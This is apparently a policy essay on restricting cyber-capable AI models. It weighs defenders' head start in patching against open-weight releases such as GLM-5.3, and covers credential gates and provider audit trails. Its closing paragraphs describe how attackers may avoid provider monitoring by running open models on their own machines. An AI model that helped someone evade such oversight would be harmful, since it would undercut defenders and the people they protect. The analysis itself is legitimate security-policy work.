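Defenders can do a lot with a head start, even if attackers eventually get the same capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, judge that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is also good at building exploits but lacks meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its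 restrictions helped, but AISI's independent estimates also give defenders a head start of several months.

Suppose defenders fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. They will have fixed 41% after five months and 52% after seven, so an attacker who arrives after seven months finds about half as many ways in. Real software also gains new flaws, and a fix helps only people who install it. The Firefox experiments exploited the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. The defenders' head start can therefore end with a dangerous period when thousands of fixes are public but many users don't yet have them.

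In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. An exploit is also only one step in an attack, and the Firefox exploit still requires a victim to visit the attacker's page. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert became more nervous and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment, but largely stood by the argument.

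The calm in the month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had worked with Mythos for about four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. A successful delay would have led to much the same calm. Victims also often discover break-ins late, so a month is too short to judge. Lambert's argument is stronger against predictions of sudden collapse than against the claim that a delay reduces harm.

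Restricting a model helps some defenders more than others. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Both can be right, because a hospital needs the extra time a restriction gives it, but a small security team denied access to the restricted model may need an open one to defend itself.

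A gate also keeps out people who might type a false claim out of curiosity but are unlikely to set up a sham firm or run a huge model on rented servers. This protection weakens once a company offers an equally capable open model through an ordinary app, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The audit trail can help even when an attacker gets past the credential checks. Anthropic detected the state-sponsored campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its model. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no provider could have seen their requests or banned their accounts. Strict checks on modest capabilities may therefore drive some attackers to models that nobody monitors. When no open model is good enough for the job, attackers have to risk detection or settle for a weaker tool.
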